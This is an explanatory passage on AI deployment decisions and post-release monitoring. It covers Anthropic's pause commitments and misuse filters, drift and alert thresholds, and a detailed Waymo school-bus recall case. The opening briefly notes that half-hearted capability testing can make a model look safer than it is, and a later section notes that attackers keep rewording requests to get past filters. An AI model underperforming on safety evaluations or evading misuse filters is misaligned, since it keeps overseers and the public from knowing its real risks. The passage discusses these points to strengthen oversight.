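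A higher score usually brings a system, such as a sign detector, closer to approval. Under a capability threshold, however, a model that scores higher on a hacking test needs stronger safeguards before it can be approved. A developer who tests half-heartedly will therefore make the model look safer than it is. Outsiders can notice this from a published report only if it describes how hard the testers tried.

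Early proposals treated these thresholds as strict gates. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer whose model failed a set of safety evaluations would pause certain research and tell other developers, who would also pause related work. They would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it has replaced this promise with commitments to add safeguards, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. A rule for pausing that binds only one company does have this weakness, but every competitor can make the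 same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but said it could not offer the model to the public because hackers might use it to break into networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a newer model, which the company released in two forms in June. The public version, Fable 5, has filters that pass questions on some dangerous topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

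This was a decision to deploy within limits, but the limits were on users and topics instead of roads and weather. Anthropic could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous abilities, so the evidence for a public release had to show that the filters worked.

The company reported that the filters were triggered in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Most flagged sessions are probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 involved serious misuse and the filters flagged 4% of all sessions, at most one flagged session in 400 would involve serious misuse. The false alarms are tolerable because the user still gets an answer from the weaker model. The trigger rate does not measure how many dangerous requests get through. That number matters more for the release decision, but it is much harder to measure because attackers keep looking for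 new wording.

According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic itself had decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous for the public, so the public version could pose a similar danger if people can easily get around its safeguards.

The same newsletter reports that President Trump had signed an executive order the week before the launch. In it, he asked AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release, and he divided the testing among several national security bodies. Thirty days gives the government a chance to find a serious problem, but it is a short time to examine a model that can do thousands of different things.

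### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as making sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

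Some coverage confused this pause with a separate decision in the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Despite its title, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mostly describes the training delay. The pause on releases is meant to keep capable models away from people who would misuse them, while the training delay gives the company time to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values.

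The pause on releases is a conditional no-go decision, which is better than a fixed-length pause because it ties the decision to evidence. But neither Nolan nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a pass mark for the filters. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the company resumes releases because the filters are good enough or because it has become impatient. Anthropic could make the condition checkable by stating in advance what share of attacks the filters must stop and letting an outside team choose the attacks.

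A developer that pauses a model's general release can still offer it to selected partners or use it internally, where it could help to build the next model. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on new capabilities. Deploying these models therefore involves a series of decisions about training, internal use, use by partners and general release, and each may need different evidence.

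The commercial setting makes self-approval harder to judge. Anthropic's shares had begun trading publicly less than two weeks earlier, and Nolan reports that they rose about 7% after the announcement. This suggests that investors do not always punish caution, but one day's price is weak evidence, and rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating at the same time.

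Outsiders also disagree with the company about how much its restraint achieves. Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Both could be right, since Amodei is describing how far the delay sets the company back, while Lifland is estimating its effect on the risk.

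Amodei does not think such decisions should remain voluntary. The essay proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, and evaluators inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. It also proposes letting the government block a release, or even internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

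Lifland supports this power because it is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits, but expects the judgement calls to be disputed whoever makes them, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. An official would face a harder version of the hospital's problem. If the worst outcome were a million times as bad as an ordinary success is good, the acceptable failure rate would be about one in a million. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take around three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the attempts of attackers who had not yet seen the model.

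## When does evidence stop supporting a decision already made?

Attackers who study a released model learn to get around its filters, so the tests that justified its release describe it less accurately over time. Most systems don't face such attackers, but their evidence can also go out of date. Retraining changes which inputs the sign detector gets wrong, and moving it to another airport changes how often those inputs occur. If crews start to rely on the warning, the detector's error rate stays the same, but the old pass mark may be too lenient.

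### What to keep and what to repeat

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that a safety case must include evidence that the system will stay safe throughout its life, and that operators should log any violation that would invalidate it. Which tests to repeat should depend on what changed, because repeating every test after every change would be so slow that it would discourage useful repairs.

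| Change | Earlier results that usually still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | Failure rates for each condition, if only the mix of conditions changed | The overall failure rate, and image tests if the camera changed |
| Different users or habits | Tests of the model alone | The hazard analysis, the pass marks and tests with users |
| A new place | Hardware tests, and results for conditions that both places share | Tests on local data, alert thresholds and local procedures |
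| A retrained model | Requirements, and test data that the developers have not trained on | All performance tests of the model, and system tests that depend on its output |
| A supplier's altered model | Tests of software that does not use the model's output | The same tests as for a retrained model |
| A discovered failure | Measured averages for the conditions tested | Any test that should have caught the failure, and the argument for the claim it contradicts |

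When only the mix of inputs changes, engineers can calculate the new error rate instead of running a new test. Suppose the sign-detection component misses 1 sign in 10,000 in ordinary light and 20 in 10,000 in low sun. If 2% of approaches have low sun, it misses about 1.4 in 10,000 overall, which is within the limit of 2. If 20% do, it misses 4.8 in 10,000, which exceeds the limit. The engineers can work this out before the aircraft visits the second airport, provided they kept separate results for low sun.

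Hodge and colleagues call such a change a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Their examples include fog thicker than the designers expected, a blurred camera, and software that receives a temperature in Fahrenheit and reads it as Celsius. Reweighting cannot help with inputs that nobody tested.

A supplier's change is harder to handle because the customer may not know about it. A company that builds on a hosted language model can send it the same few hundred test questions every day. A clear shift in the answers means something changed. Steady answers are weaker evidence that nothing changed, since a change may affect only other questions.

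### Logs and alert thresholds

For the sign detector, monitoring could work like this:

1. On every approach to a sign, the aircraft records the software version, the time, its position, the brightness and sharpness of the images, the twelve network results and the component's verdict.
2. It keeps the images behind every warning and a random sample of the rest. If it kept only the warnings, engineers could study false alarms but would have no images of missed signs.
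3. Software on the ground compares the records with a map of the airport's signs and counts the misses.
4. If a count reaches its alert threshold, an engineer investigates.
5. Until the engineer has an answer, the airline follows a rule that it agreed beforehand, such as switching the detector off in low sun.

The threshold in step 4 is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. Suppose the fleet makes 10,000 approaches a month and six missed signs trigger an alert. If misses are independent, the chances are as follows.

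| True rate of missed signs | Expected misses per month | Chance of an alert in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 (the limit) | 2 | 1.7% |
| 4 in 10,000 | 4 | 21% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 10 | 93% |

A fivefold increase in misses would almost certainly trigger an alert within two months, but a doubling would take nearly five months on average. With a threshold of four misses, the airline would notice a doubling in about two months. But it would also get a false alarm about one month in seven even if misses stayed at the permitted rate, and engineers who investigate many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Counting is no use for failures that could kill someone, because a single one should start an investigation.

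### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can also detect unusual inputs before anything goes wrong. A common method measures how far the list of numbers that a network computes internally for each image is from the lists for the training images. Engineers set a cut-off, for example at the distance that only 1% of familiar images exceed. A single image beyond the cut-off means little, but if the share of such images rises from 1% to 10% in a week, the surroundings or the camera have probably changed.

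A distance check flags unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones the model gets wrong. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The model may also fail to learn some other sign because of how its developers trained it. A distance check has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and a fair chance of flagging the rare one, but it will probably pass the third, which looks just like the training images. The check can also reject inputs that the model handles well, as SMIRK's safety cage did with the construction worker.

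Some limits are easier to monitor directly. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) express the operating conditions of a self-parking car as measurable ranges, such as visibility in metres for fog and centimetres per hour for rain. While the car drives, software measures these conditions and recalculates how much confidence to place in the obstacle detector.

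They also used an algorithm to refine the limits from simulated drives, and the results need a human check. Read literally, one of the learned rules allows the car to operate at higher speeds in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, but not when visibility is better. That rule is undesirable and probably reflects a quirk of the simulated drives.

### Correct answers that arrive late or never

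The sign detector is unusually easy to monitor because its output can be checked against the airport map the same day. In breast screening, some missed cancers are found up to two years later, when the hospital may already be using a newer version of the system.

Sometimes the correct answer is never observed because staff act on the model's prediction. If a sepsis alarm prompts a nurse to act and the patient stays well, the log shows an alert without sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. The model would then appear less accurate in a hospital that responds well to its alarms. Retraining on these records could lead the model to classify such patients as safe.

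Experts can supply some of the missing answers by checking a random sample, but this is slow when errors are rare. Suppose software clears 10,000 chest X-rays a month as normal and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If radiologists reread a random 2% of them, they will find an error about once every five months. Rereading the X-rays that look most unusual may find errors sooner, but engineers can't treat the error rate in that group as the overall error rate.

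### Field indicators

Monitoring is more useful when a team starts from the safety argument and chooses, for each claim and assumption, measurements that would show if it were false in service. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. A team that instead monitors whatever is easy to log may collect a lot of data that is not relevant to any decision.

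| Claim or assumption | Field indicator | What an alert would undermine |
|---|---|---|
| The component misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 | Missed signs per 10,000 signs on the map | The claim itself |
| Pilots keep their own lookout | How often crews slow down before the warning | The lenient severity class, and so the pass mark |
| The camera is firmly mounted | Movement of the horizon in the image from flight to flight | Every test result that assumes a correct view |

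The last two indicators are useful because they can trigger an alert before the component misses a sign. They also make it clearer how to respond. If crews have stopped looking out, the airline has to restore the lookout or apply the stricter limit for a major failure, rather than retrain the network.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the arm was back in. Waymo's own field monitoring found the event, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

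The public learned of the problem from a local television station in Atlanta. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus. The car passed close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA, which opened a preliminary evaluation in October. The regulator noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

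Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated August 20. Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and this feature had not caused the behaviour before. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. As a result, the feature could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on. The earlier school-bus results no longer held, even though the update changed prediction and not the feature itself.

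Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30 an internal committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and by November 17 every affected car had it. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10, after it had already updated them all. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district's record was less reassuring. It had counted 19 violations by November 20. In one of them, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five of the Austin violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. The rollout took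 until November 17, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In a November 24 email, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would pause, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

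By mid-January the district's count had reached 24. One of the new cases had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus on the morning of January 12 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix may have worked as intended here, but the system still failed because one wrong answer from a person overrode the car's correct decision.

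Five human drivers also passed that bus. But Pickford, a school district official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026), said that a ticket usually changes how a human driver behaves, and complained that "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is fair up to a point. Unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in shared software affects the whole fleet until engineers repair it. After the repair, no car should repeat it.

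On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". It also welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

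A query is a set of questions and not a finding that the fix failed, although it can lead to a new recall.

### What would have shown that the fix worked?

A majority of incidents after the fix is weak evidence that it failed unless the incident rate is also known. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. If NHTSA's count runs to early November 2026, the period after the fix has roughly 35 school weeks. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80% of incidents would come after the fix. If the true share were 60%, the weekly rate would have dropped by about two thirds, and the rate per mile would have dropped further if the fleet grew.

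The Austin district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week in November. The fix did not end the violations, as five more occurred by mid-January, over about five school weeks, or roughly one a week. With so few events, the 95% upper bound on the later rate is 2.1 a week, so the fix may not have reduced the overall rate.

Waymo's record since March is much stronger. If violations had continued at one a week, about 20 would have occurred in the school weeks since then, but there were no citations. However, a citation depends on more than the car's behaviour. Education Week (2026) describes violations that bus cameras recorded and the district then reported to the police, and the September 22 event led to no citation. Waymo also kept working on the problem after November, so the months without citations may be evidence for a later version of the software. In that case, the present cars could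 be safe around buses even though the recall remedy was inadequate.

Waymo could have produced better evidence before the rollout by replaying every known incident with the new software and publishing how many cars stayed put. It reported "successful validation" without describing the validation. It could also have stated the claim as a rate, such as passes per 10,000 stopped buses that its cars meet, so that a growing fleet would not distort the result. The districts' cameras could have supplied an independent count. They would also have recorded human drivers, providing the comparison needed to evaluate Waymo's claim.

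Even then, Waymo would have needed four school weeks without a violation to show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that Austin's rate had halved, and 20 to show a 90% reduction. In November, it could reasonably say that it had found and removed a cause, but it could not yet know that its cars would stay stopped for school buses.

### Changes approved in advance

If every update needed a new approval, companies would have a reason to leave known faults in place. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a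 maker specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

A plan for an eye-screening system might allow retraining for one new type of camera. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 95% of severe cases in fresh images from that camera and to reject no more than 15% of images. If the new version fails either requirement, the company keeps the old one. Using the system to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan and require a new application.

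The advantage is that the company commits to its pass marks before it has a new version to defend. The protocol should compare each version with the one the FDA first approved, so that small losses cannot add up as they can in a chain of 510(k) clearances. It should also require fresh test data for each version.

No plan can cover an effect nobody expected. If Waymo had operated under one, better prediction of other road users would have been an obvious candidate for the list of permitted changes. The protocol would have detected the school-bus fault only if it included a test in which a school bus stayed stopped for long enough.

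### Suspension and rollback

When an indicator crosses its limit, the operator can narrow the operating conditions, roll back to an earlier version or stop the service. Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that defines the immediate action, how to assess the alert and how to correct the problem. It should also name someone who can act without waiting for a meeting.

Waymo has narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive before. In 2026 it found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While still developing a remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, all affected cars had these changes by April 20. After several robotaxis had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, a further recall in June covered nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of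 driving in construction zones*).

A rollback is attractive because the old version already has a track record. It works only if the operator has kept that version and it still suits current operating conditions. The school-bus fault appeared with Waymo's August release, so rolling back in October would probably have removed the fault some weeks before the fix arrived. It would also have removed the release's improvements, possibly including safety repairs. Waymo has not published a comparison of rolling back and fixing the new release.

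The argument against suspending the service is that passengers would have travelled in other cars, and human drivers have more injury crashes per mile than Waymo. This is a serious argument against stopping the whole fleet, but a much weaker one against keeping the cars off streets with school bus stops for a few hours a day. That restriction would have disrupted the service little and protected children who had not chosen to take part.

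A suspension also needs a condition for ending it. The Austin district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school hours until it could "guarantee" that they would obey the law, which no amount of testing can do. Waymo also could not have offered 20 school weeks without a violation, because its cars would never have met a school bus during the suspension. The solution would have been to return in stages, starting with tests on closed ground using the district's own buses, then driving during school hours with a trained operator on board, and then running a few driverless cars. The bus cameras could have been used to count violations throughout.
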